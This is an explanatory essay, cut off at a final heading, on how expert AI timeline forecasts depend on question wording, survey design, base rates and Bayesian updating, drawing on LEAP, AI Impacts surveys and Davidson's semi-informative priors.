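# How Experts' AI Timeline Forecasts Respond to Narratives and to Historical Data

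## What a timeline forecast is and what can change it

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of capability, such as the ability to do most paid work at least as well as people do. Computer scientists, economists and experienced forecasters have made such estimates in surveys and tournaments for more than a decade, and officials, investors and heads of AI companies rely partly on them when making plans. The estimates differ by decades and change over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review drafted largely by language models under the researchers' direction, found that expert forecasts had shifted over five years from mid-century towards the near term. During those years, forecasters saw measured trends rise, tried new systems, read detailed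 stories about the future and listened to one another's arguments. The forecasts alone don't show which of these caused the shift.

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined milestone. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, 30% by 2040, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2070 and 90% by 2100. The remaining 10% covers every later date and the possibility that it never arrives. Her median year is 2050, because she gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving by then. Other quantiles work the same way, so her 75th percentile is 2070 and her 25th is somewhere between 2035 and 2040. A journalist who reports only "2050" leaves out the 20% chance that the milestone arrives by 2035, which may matter most to people who have to prepare for it.

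The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the surveyed panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median forecast put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. Because these dates are conditional, someone who held exactly these numbers would give only a 40% overall chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and would reach 50% some years later. The dates are also for agreement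 among panelists, which could come later than the system itself.

People can also disagree because they have different events in mind. Sarma and colleagues point out that a capability may exist inside one company well before ordinary products include it, and even longer before it shows up in productivity or employment. A researcher who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. The wording of the question also shifts the answer, even when the event is the same.

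### Whose forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025, asking domain experts, superforecasters and members of the public five or six questions about once a month. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) in 2022 to make forecasts and argue with one another.

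Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject and don't need a forecasting record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how LEAP's organisers looked for heavily cited computer scientists and economists, staff of AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. Of the experts recruited, 339 completed at least one of the first three surveys. LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters, who have verified records of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Most of them finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament on world affairs run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Nobody in either group has a record of forecasting when AGI will arrive.

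Forecast results can also depend on which experts agree to answer. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement about directing resources towards improving the world, made up 14% of those invited to join LEAP's expert sample but 28% of those who responded. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the sample to correct for this and found that the headline results barely changed. That is reassuring about the traits they measured, but respondents could still differ from non-respondents in ways they didn't measure.

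A median forecast can hide how much experts disagree. On one LEAP question, about the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median forecast was 18%, but a quarter of the experts said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more. Across all the questions that let people express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to each forecaster's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between forecasters. New evidence could therefore narrow each expert's range without reducing the disagreement between them.

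### Records and stories

Forecasters work from two kinds of material, historical data and narratives. Historical data are records of what has happened, including measured trends and base rates (how often events of a given kind have occurred in comparable cases). A narrative is an account of causally linked events leading to an outcome. A scenario is a narrative about one possible future, written in enough detail for readers to imagine it or forecast against it.

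LEAP gives respondents some historical data by showing them a baseline figure wherever one exists. For the question about work hours, the baseline was 2%. A later version of the paper behind that figure gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts' 18% was nine times the original baseline but is only a little over four times the revised midpoint. Historical data can be wrong, or at least provisional, and forecasts that rely on them can repeat their errors.

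The idea that people use past records and the details of a case differently goes back to the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*. They separated distributional information, the spread of outcomes in similar cases, from singular information, the evidence about the case at hand. When a publisher predicts how a new novel will sell, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of other novels are distributional. They argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. This can lead to errors in planning. For example, a building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, and a planner who pictures the job step by step tends to miss that. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long such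 projects usually take.

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) blamed over-optimistic forecasts on the inside view, which ties predictions to plans and scenarios. Forecasters now use "inside view" to mean forecasting from the particular causes at work in the case at hand, and "outside view" to mean forecasting from the record of similar cases. The paper held that, when both are applied with equal skill, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate" (quoted in a mailing-list post, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*). Kahneman was more careful in McKinsey Quarterly, where he described his own curriculum-writing team. A colleague had compared the team with similar ones and arrived at a grim forecast that proved remarkably accurate, but Kahneman called that accuracy a fluke. He wrote that a well-chosen set of comparison cases indicates roughly what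 to expect.

Comparison cases for AI are hard to find. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of an essentially unique problem, with little or no distributional information to consult, and the date of AGI seems at least as unusual. They suggested that a forecaster can sometimes find a class of similar cases by changing the quantity being compared. For example, the costs of new products differ too much to compare, but the percentages by which they exceeded their budgets may be comparable. A forecaster could try this with AI by asking how far past predictions of new technologies missed their dates, though it is debatable whether those technologies resemble AI closely enough.

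### Cases that fit both descriptions

Historical data doesn't always go with the outside view, nor narratives with the inside view, and people use both terms loosely. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021), a prominent forecaster, listed the things he had heard people call by each name. "Outside view" had come to cover base rates, trend lines, deference to surveys and a feeling that an idea sounded too weird. His rough impression was that only about a fifth of uses involved a class of comparable cases, and he worried that the other uses were gaining credibility from that method's good reputation. He proposed dropping both terms. One reviewer replied that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful distinction. Another reader kept the terms for a broader contrast between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo's complaint about loose usage seems right, and the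 narrow definitions above address most of it.

Trend lines appear on both of Kokotajlo's lists. An extrapolation counted as outside view unless someone argued for extending that trend rather than another, which made it inside view. But a forecaster always needs such an argument, even if it is unstated, because the record stops at today. Sarma and colleagues give an example from METR, an organisation that measures the time horizon of AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes at a stated success rate. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, with signs of a faster pace towards the end. Extending the whole series suggested that AI systems would complete week-long software projects in the late 2020s, while extending only the recent stretch suggested they could do so as early as late 2026 or early 2027.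 The measurements can't settle which stretch to extend, so the forecaster needs a small narrative about what is driving progress and whether it will last.

The Biological Anchors model, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, was also on both lists. It extrapolates from historical data on computing power to project when computing power will match estimates of the computation a human brain performs. Its forecast also depends on the assumption that general intelligence requires about that much computing, which is a claim about causes.

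Scenarios are narratives that can also draw on historical data. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells a story in which AI systems take over AI research and capabilities then climb steeply. The story starts from systems that already existed, and a separate timelines forecast accompanied it. A reader whose forecast changes after reading it may be responding to the extrapolation, the plot, or both.

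A single benchmark result can also change a forecast. When LEAP's survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. This is one data point with a date, a success rate and a margin of error, but people usually hear that AI has leapt ahead of the forecasts or has begun to take over research. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that every few months a new benchmark result excites journalists and the nuance disappears. Good Judgment's business is superforecasting, so it isn't neutral, but the pattern is easy to recognise. In January 2026,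 Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents, drew wide attention on even less evidence, until security researchers found that people had directed most of the activity.

### How far evidence should move a forecast

Probability theory has a standard for updates, meaning changes in a stated probability or date after new information or argument. It is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something will happen with the chance that it won't. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

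odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Take the forecaster from the beginning, who gave her milestone a 20% chance by 2035. A new system now passes a hard test, and she judges this result three times as likely if the milestone will arrive by 2035 as if it will arrive later or never. Her odds go from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4. To turn odds of 3 to 4 back into a probability, she divides 3 by 3 + 4, which gives about 43%. If the result tells her nothing about which of the later dates is right, she shrinks all of those in proportion, and the whole distribution shifts:

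| Milestone reached by | Before the result | After the result |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 20% | 43% |
| 2040 | 30% | 50% |
| 2050 | 50% | 64% |
| 2070 | 75% | 82% |
| 2100 | 90% | 93% |

The forecaster's median year has moved from 2050 to 2040 on one moderately strong piece of evidence. The ten-year revision follows arithmetically from that evidence, though a change that large can look like panic or following a trend.

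The same evidence moves people by different amounts depending on their starting forecast. Someone who started at 50% for 2035 should go to 75%, while someone who started at 2% should go only to about 6%, even if both gave the evidence the same weight. So the size of a change in percentage points doesn't show how seriously someone took the evidence unless we also know where they started.

In practice, the hard part is estimating the likelihood ratio. A result that everyone expected, whether they thought the milestone was near or far, has a ratio close to one and should not change anyone's forecast. For the Mythos measurement, a forecaster would have to estimate how probable 3 hours by early May was if AGI is close, and how probable it was if AGI is decades away. Hearing about the same measurement again, on a podcast or in a scenario, adds almost no evidence, although it may well feel like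 more.

The rule is awkward to apply to narratives, because a story about 2030 is not an observation of 2030, and inventing one shouldn't raise anyone's probability. A story can still justify changing a forecast if it contains a fact the reader didn't know, or shows a route to the milestone that the reader had never considered and so had given no weight. In the second case, the reader is correcting the old forecast more than adding evidence to it. A base rate can also be new evidence. Kahneman and Tversky warned against equating base-rate data with the "prior", the probability a person holds before new evidence comes in. Base-rate data is defined by the kind of information it is, so someone who learns it after forming an opinion should update on it like any other evidence.

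For each kind of input, we can ask how much it changes experts' AI timeline forecasts and how much it should. The cleanest test of the first question would randomly give some experts a narrative and others a historical data series, then compare how they revise their forecasts. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the answer has to come from related evidence, some of it about other people and other questions.

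## How the wording of the question changes the answer

AI timeline forecasts change a lot when the evidence stays the same and only the question changes. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers were randomly assigned different versions of a question, and those who answered one version put human-level AI twice as far in the future as those who answered another. We need to know how large this effect is before we credit a story or a trend line with changing a forecast.

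### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers several times about the future of their field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. For the 2023 survey, the team invited everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues for AI research. About 18,500 people received invitations and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 survey covered only two of those venues and had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17%.

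In 2023, the team offered participants $50 and kept the invitations vague to avoid attracting a disproportionate number of people with strong views about AI's future. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive, and many of the others were probably working out an answer on the spot. People in industry and highly cited authors replied less often than others. This could skew the overall dates, but it can't explain a difference between two versions of a question, because random assignment gives each version roughly the same mix of people.

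Questions about dates came in two formats. In the fixed-probability format, researchers estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-year format, they estimated the probability that the milestone would arrive by each of three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The team randomly assigned half of the respondents to each format, and everyone kept the same format throughout.

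The main milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to consider only whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years (about 2040) in the fixed-probability format and after 34 years (about 2057) in the fixed-year format.

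The gap between the two question formats is larger than most of the differences between groups of researchers. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, while citation count and years in the field made no significant difference. The gap between formats also exceeds the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That shift is probably real, since both surveys used both formats and Grace and colleagues found a significant shift among people who answered in the fixed-probability format alone. But if one survey had used only fixed years and the next only fixed probabilities, a reader could have mistaken the effect of the new format for a change in researchers' views.

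Fixed years also led to later dates in 2016 and 2022, but the experiment doesn't show why. The years in the question may act as anchors, pulling estimates towards them. The two formats may also differ in how easily people can express doubt. Someone who suspects that HLMI may never arrive can give low probabilities for all three fixed years. The other format asks her for a year by which she would be 90% sure that HLMI will have arrived. She could type "never", as some people did, but she would have to think of that answer herself.

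### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives only three points, so the median year reported in headlines depends on how the researchers fill in the rest. Grace and colleagues fitted each person's answers with a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%. Two numbers determine a gamma curve, so even the best fit usually doesn't pass through all three points.

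Suppose a researcher gives a milestone a 10% chance within 10 years, 19% within 20 and 41% within 50. Those answers match one of the simplest gamma curves, in which the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in each decade if it hasn't arrived already. Extended further, the curve reaches 50% after about 66 years. The questions stopped at 50 years, so this median depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

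The next step is to average everyone's curves at each date:

combined probability by year t = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here F₁(t) is the first respondent's fitted probability that the milestone has arrived by year t, and n is the number of respondents. The combined median year is when this average reaches 50%.

The year when the average of all respondents' probability curves reaches 50% can differ a great deal from the middle respondent's median year. If three fifths of a group have a median year of 2045 and the other two fifths give the milestone almost no chance this century, the middle respondent's median year is 2045. But the averaged curve is only at about 30% in 2045, and it won't reach 50% until the first group's own probability reaches about 83%. Averaging is a reasonable way to account for how strongly the doubters doubt, but two surveys of people with identical opinions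 could report different dates if one averages the curves and the other uses the middle respondent's median year.

### The same two formats with another milestone

A later survey of AI researchers used both formats and found no significant difference in the median years. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked when an AI system would first have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. A system could in principle do every job without being conscious in this way. In May 2024, 582 researchers from the same six venues and 825 US adults took part. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received an invitation replied.

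Each person answered in one format. The researchers' median answers were:

| Fixed-year format | Fixed-probability format |
|---|---|
| 1% by 2024 | 10% by 2030 |
| 25% by 2034 | 50% by 2050 |
| 70% by 2100 | 90% by 2100 |

Only 2100 appears in both columns, and the fixed-probability answers express more confidence for that date, as we would expect from the AI Impacts result. But when Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the years in which the curves reached 50%, the formats didn't differ significantly (p = .882). If the format had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 88% of the time.

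This is weaker evidence against a format effect than it looks. The test seems to have pooled the researchers with the public. It also compared the rank order of individual median years, so how far away the most doubtful people put theirs hardly affected the result, whereas it does affect an average of curves. In the fixed-probability format, the middle half of the researchers put their 50% year anywhere from 2034 to 2100, and a spread that wide could easily hide a modest effect. The result does show that we can't assume the doubling in the AI Impacts survey applies to every milestone.

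In the fixed-probability format, respondents also couldn't answer "never", which Dreksler and colleagues warn may have made the dates too early. On a separate question, researchers gave an average chance of 29% that no AI system would ever have subjective experience, although the median was 10%. Anyone who puts that chance above 10% can't truthfully give a date by which the probability of an AI system having subjective experience will reach 90%.

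The same questionnaire also used a third format, a menu of four options: 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never". Respondents chose the earliest year in which an AI system was more than 50% likely to have each of several mental capacities. For subjective experience, 59% of the researchers chose 2024 or 2034, but when researchers could name any year, fewer than half put their 50% year at 2034 or earlier. The menu had no option between 2034 and 2100, so many researchers whose real answer was a year like 2050 may have picked 2034 as the nearest. The menu also came before the survey's fuller definition of subjective experience, which could explain part of the difference.

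The name of the capacity also affected the answers. When the menu question was about "valenced experience", which covers states such as pleasure and pain, the share of researchers choosing 2024 or 2034 fell to 42%, and the share choosing "never" rose from 12% to 21%. The survey's definition of subjective experience already included pleasure and pain as examples, so the answers apparently depend on whether people have those states in mind.

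### Tasks and occupations

An even larger gap in the AI Impacts surveys lies between two milestones that sound almost the same. Besides HLMI, Grace and colleagues asked about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The instructions about feasibility and about jobs like jury service were the same. These were the combined forecasts in 2023:

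| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2027 | 2047 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 2037 | 2116 |

The median year for FAOL is 69 years later than the median year for HLMI, although FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't an accident of one sample. Grace and colleagues call it surprising and say they don't know what explains it.

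One difference between the questions is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. People answering the FAOL question could allow for wars, bans or depressions, which would push their dates back. However, they would have to expect very severe disruption for this to account for most of the 69-year gap between the forecasts.

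The other difference is what respondents had just been thinking about. Before the FAOL question, they forecast when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They also had to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and forecast when that would happen. Their most common suggestions were jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in the sciences, so many of them seem to have chosen work close to their own. By the time they reached FAOL, they had already forecast a date for a specific hard case, whereas the phrase "every task" doesn't bring anything as specific to mind.

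This explanation seems more promising, and the forecasts for single occupations give it some support. The combined dates for surgeons and AI researchers are also later than the date for HLMI, even though HLMI would include all the work in both jobs. Thinking about a particular job seems to make people more cautious, perhaps because they remember parts of it that a list of tasks would leave out.

The method of combining answers may have widened the gap further. The two milestones are only ten years apart at the 10% level. The 50% date for FAOL is 2116, 93 years after the survey, but respondents in the fixed-year format gave no answers about dates more than 50 years ahead, so their forecasts beyond that point come from extending a fitted curve. There is good reason to believe that researchers give later dates when asked about occupations, but the specific date of 2116 is much less well supported.

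Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how long they had worked in an area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. They then extended each rate of progress in a straight line. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. Of the three questions, this one came closest to asking for historical data, and it produced the earliest date. However, the difference from HLMI is small, and one area reaching human level is a much smaller event than machines mastering every task. The straight line may also give dates that are too late, because most respondents thought progress had sped up during their careers.

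A newspaper that reports 2047 as the year AI researchers expect machines to overtake people has therefore chosen one of several answers. Grace and colleagues accept that such large effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of even the averaged forecasts. They still think the answers are useful alongside other evidence, such as trends and comparisons with similar events, because few people know the technology better than the researchers surveyed.

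### A demanding definition

LEAP's AGI question, from April and May 2026, avoids some of this trouble by defining the milestone in detail, including the share of tasks (90%) and the rank of the professionals AI must outperform (the 90th percentile). The Forecasting Research Institute measures those professionals by their performance in 2025, so the target doesn't rise as people learn to work with AI.

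Each condition rules out some system that a reader might otherwise call AGI. The definition excludes a system that only matches the average lawyer, one that excels at every office job except one, one that does everything but at ten times the cost of labour, and one that a company keeps for its own research. Superforecasters and experts both gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel will recognise such a system before 2100. The conditional median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

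A headline that leaves out the condition makes the forecast date look several years earlier. Someone who held exactly the experts' median views would give the condition an 80% chance of being met, so they would reach an overall probability of 50% only when the conditional probability reached 62.5%. That happens in about 2057, halfway between the experts' median years for 50% and 75%. This is only a rough estimate of the difference, because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers and there may be no expert who holds all of these views.

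The experts' 2050 isn't directly comparable with the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, so the later date doesn't show that experts became slightly more cautious over two and a half years of rapid progress. LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists. Their date is conditional, and it is the median respondent's answer, while the 2047 date comes from an average of curves. HLMI is also harder to reach than LEAP's AGI in that it covers physical work and has to be cheaper than human labour, but easier in that it only has to be feasible, while LEAP's AGI has to be on sale and recognised by a majority of the panel.

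Even a carefully defined milestone can be described inconsistently when forecasts are reported. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes the milestone as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The top human performance is a higher standard than the main text's 90th percentile, and "the vast majority" is vaguer than its 90%, so the footnote and the main text describe different events.

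### Forecasting a vote

A dispute over LEAP's first survey, in 2025, concerned both the options that panelists saw and the quantity they had to estimate. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the state of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can write respectable short stories, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days and develops new cures for cancer.

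Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that even the slow scenario involved a great deal of progress and that panelists had no slower option. This could anchor panelists by making the slow scenario look like the least progress anyone should expect. Bouchard thought the lowest option should have been a future in which AI more or less stagnates. As evidence that the slow scenario assumed too much progress, the post later cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the community didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. This evidence is suggestive, although Metaculus's description of the robot doesn't exactly match the scenario's.

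Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP paper, replied under the post, noting that forum comments by the Institute's staff aren't its official positions. He argued that the question asked which scenario would be the *best match*, so anyone who expected stagnation could choose "slow", and that the panelists were sophisticated enough to see this. He said that adding scenarios would have made a long survey longer, that tired respondents give worse answers, and that other LEAP questions covered the full range of outcomes. He added that some people had complained of the opposite, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

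Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the Institute, defended the question by noting that the slow scenario received only 28%, which suggested to him that most experts didn't regard it as a high bar. Bouchard replied that a high figure could also have been used to defend the question, as evidence that experts had seen past the framing. A defence that fits any result can't show that the question was unbiased. Testing for bias requires giving two versions of the question to random halves of the panel, as AI Impacts did with its formats.

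Bouchard is right on this point, but the argument establishes only that the anchoring is possible, not how large it is. To show how large such effects can get, Bouchard cited an earlier study by the Institute in which members of the public estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. Their median estimate was 5% when they answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of other rare events. Murphy considered this more a problem of measuring very small probabilities than of phrasing. He said that the Institute was testing framing within LEAP and would publish more about those tests.

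The second objection was that the report and the Institute's announcement first gave the chance of rapid progress as 23%, which was the average expert's answer to a different question. Panelists had to estimate what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Bouchard compared this to asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. That share will be close to 0% or 100%, whatever the probability of an eruption is today.

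A forecaster who wants to minimise her average squared error should report the expected share of votes. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Her expected share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%, more than twice her probability of rapid progress. Another panelist could also answer 22.5% because he is certain that the world will be ambiguous and that slightly under a quarter of the panel will lean towards "rapid". The same answer can therefore reflect very different beliefs. Some respondents may also have read the question differently. One forecaster said in the discussion that he had taken it to ask for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes.

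Murphy said the Institute chose the wording so that it could reward accuracy. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but somebody can count the panel's votes. He agreed at once that the published results should have included the words "best matching", though at first he defended calling them probabilities. By early December 2025 the Institute had changed the report and its announcement to state that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. LEAP's later AGI question also depends on the panel's opinion, but it asks for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree, so its 80% is a real probability.

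## Base rates and anchors

Nobody has yet built AGI by the definitions forecasters use, so decades of attempts with no successes give a base rate of zero. Taken literally, that rate implies AGI will never arrive, but the same reasoning in 1900 would have wrongly ruled out powered flight.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report written for the funder Open Philanthropy, showed how to get a more sensible number from the same record. It defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year most people give for the start of AI research, and has since heard only how much effort researchers were putting in and that they hadn't succeeded. He asks what chance she should give AGI by the end of 2036.

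### A forecast from seventy years of failure

Davidson started from a puzzle posed by the mathematician Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance was equally plausible at the start. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 4/5 after three sunrises and approaches 1 as N grows. For AI, with 64 years of failure by 2020, the same rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about 20% by 2036.

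Davidson thought 20% was much too high. Before any research had begun, Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, although ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The result also depends on the unit of time, and counting months instead of years raises the ten-year chance to 99%.

His solution was to choose a realistic chance for the first trial and let the failures lower it from there. In the simplest version:

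chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (1/p + n)

Here p is the first-trial chance and n is the number of failures so far. Laplace's rule is the case where p is 1/2. Davidson's central estimate for p was 1/300. If we count every year from 1956 through 2025 as a failure, n is 70 and the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/370. Each further failure adds one to the denominator, so the chance of ten more failures is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 369/379. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore about 2.6%. In general, the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is k / (1/p + n + k − 1).

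In Davidson's model, someone who started with a 1/300 yearly chance of AGI being developed would lower it only to 1/370 after seventy years of failure, because seventy years is little evidence about a project expected to take centuries. Someone who started at 1/2 would have dropped to 1/72. A very low forecast therefore comes mainly from the starting assumption. Under the model, anyone who gave AGI less than about 5% by 2036 must have expected, before research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

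| First-trial chance | Chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020 |
|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% |

Davidson estimated the first-trial chance from comparison cases, all of which he admits are weak. He found ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build most relevant, and listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list excludes failures, he lowered his estimate to a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to a first-trial chance of 1/300. Technologies that transformed work and society have been rare enough to imply a first-trial chance below 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures have the best data, with about a 1 in 170 chance of a solution in any year, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

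The starting date affects the forecast less when each year is weighted by its technological progress, since a year in the Bronze Age produced far less new technology than a year in the 1990s. One could start counting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then. If every year counts equally, the added years of failure lower the chance by 2036 to about 0.2%. With Davidson's weighting, the period before 1956 shrinks to about 139 trials and the forecast rises back to 3.1%.

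A more basic complaint is that AI research isn't a series of trials. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, a visual guide to the model, describes it as treating each calendar year as an attempt with a constant chance of success. In a comment on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, one reader objected that there is no clear first trial, let alone a sensible probability for it, and called the method useless. Davidson agrees that the constant chance is unrealistic, but he defends the trials as just a convenient way to spread probability over how long AGI might take. A first-trial chance of 1/300, for example, means a 50% chance of success within 299 years, and a reader can judge that claim without believing that anyone makes one attempt each year. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order,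 and after a few decades their yearly chances came within a factor of two of his own.

### Counting effort instead of years

The isolated forecaster also knows how much work has gone into AI, and a year with ten thousand researchers should count for more than a year with fifty. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI, so that a year contains more trials when the field is growing faster.

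He treated 4.3% a year, the average growth of US research from 1930 to 2014, as normal, and set the first-trial chance so that a field growing at that rate would get the same forecast as before. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown faster, by about 11% a year for two decades, and at that rate a calendar year contains roughly two and a half times the normal number of trials. The 64 years before 2020 then count as about 159 normal years of failure, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40 normal years of new attempts. The chance by 2036 becomes 40 / (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, twice the result from counting calendar years.

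Davidson's third definition of a trial was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing used to develop a single AI system. Computing had become about 100 billion times cheaper since 1956, and he expected prices to fall another hundredfold by 2036. GPT-3, the largest language model he considered, had cost about $4.6 million to train, and he tried guesses of $100 million and $100 billion for the largest training run by 2036. He also assumed that five doublings of computing were worth about one doubling of research effort. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 7% with the lower spending and 13% with the higher.

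He raised his central figure for computing to 15% after considering how much computation a human brain performs. One of his arguments assumed that nobody could have built AGI before a training run used as much computation as a brain performs in two weeks. If so, almost none of the earlier failures count as evidence, because success was impossible at the time.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
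|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson gave each definition an initial weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. After adjusting the weights for the failures so far, he got a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036. Even this careful use of base rates, which forecasters often cite as a check on speculation, left an eighteenfold range. The computing version also depends on a forecast of prices and spending, so it doesn't rest on historical data alone.

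The model deliberately ignores how close AI systems have come to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were far from AGI, but by 2026 the same omission could make them too low. We can use the odds form of Bayes' rule to estimate how much other evidence today's experts must be using. Someone who held the median views of LEAP's experts in spring 2026 would give AGI about a 20% chance by the end of 2039 (25% of 80%), or odds of 1 to 4. With a first-trial chance of 1/300, and counting calendar years from the start of 2026, the model gives 3.7%, or odds of about 1 to 26. Raising the model's odds to 1 to 4 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio between six and seven.

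The comparison is rough because the two definitions of AGI differ, but a likelihood ratio of six or seven isn't unreasonably high. A forecaster can accept both Davidson's base rate and the experts' forecast by judging recent progress to be six or seven times as likely if AGI arrives by 2039 as if it arrives later or never.

### Always twenty years away

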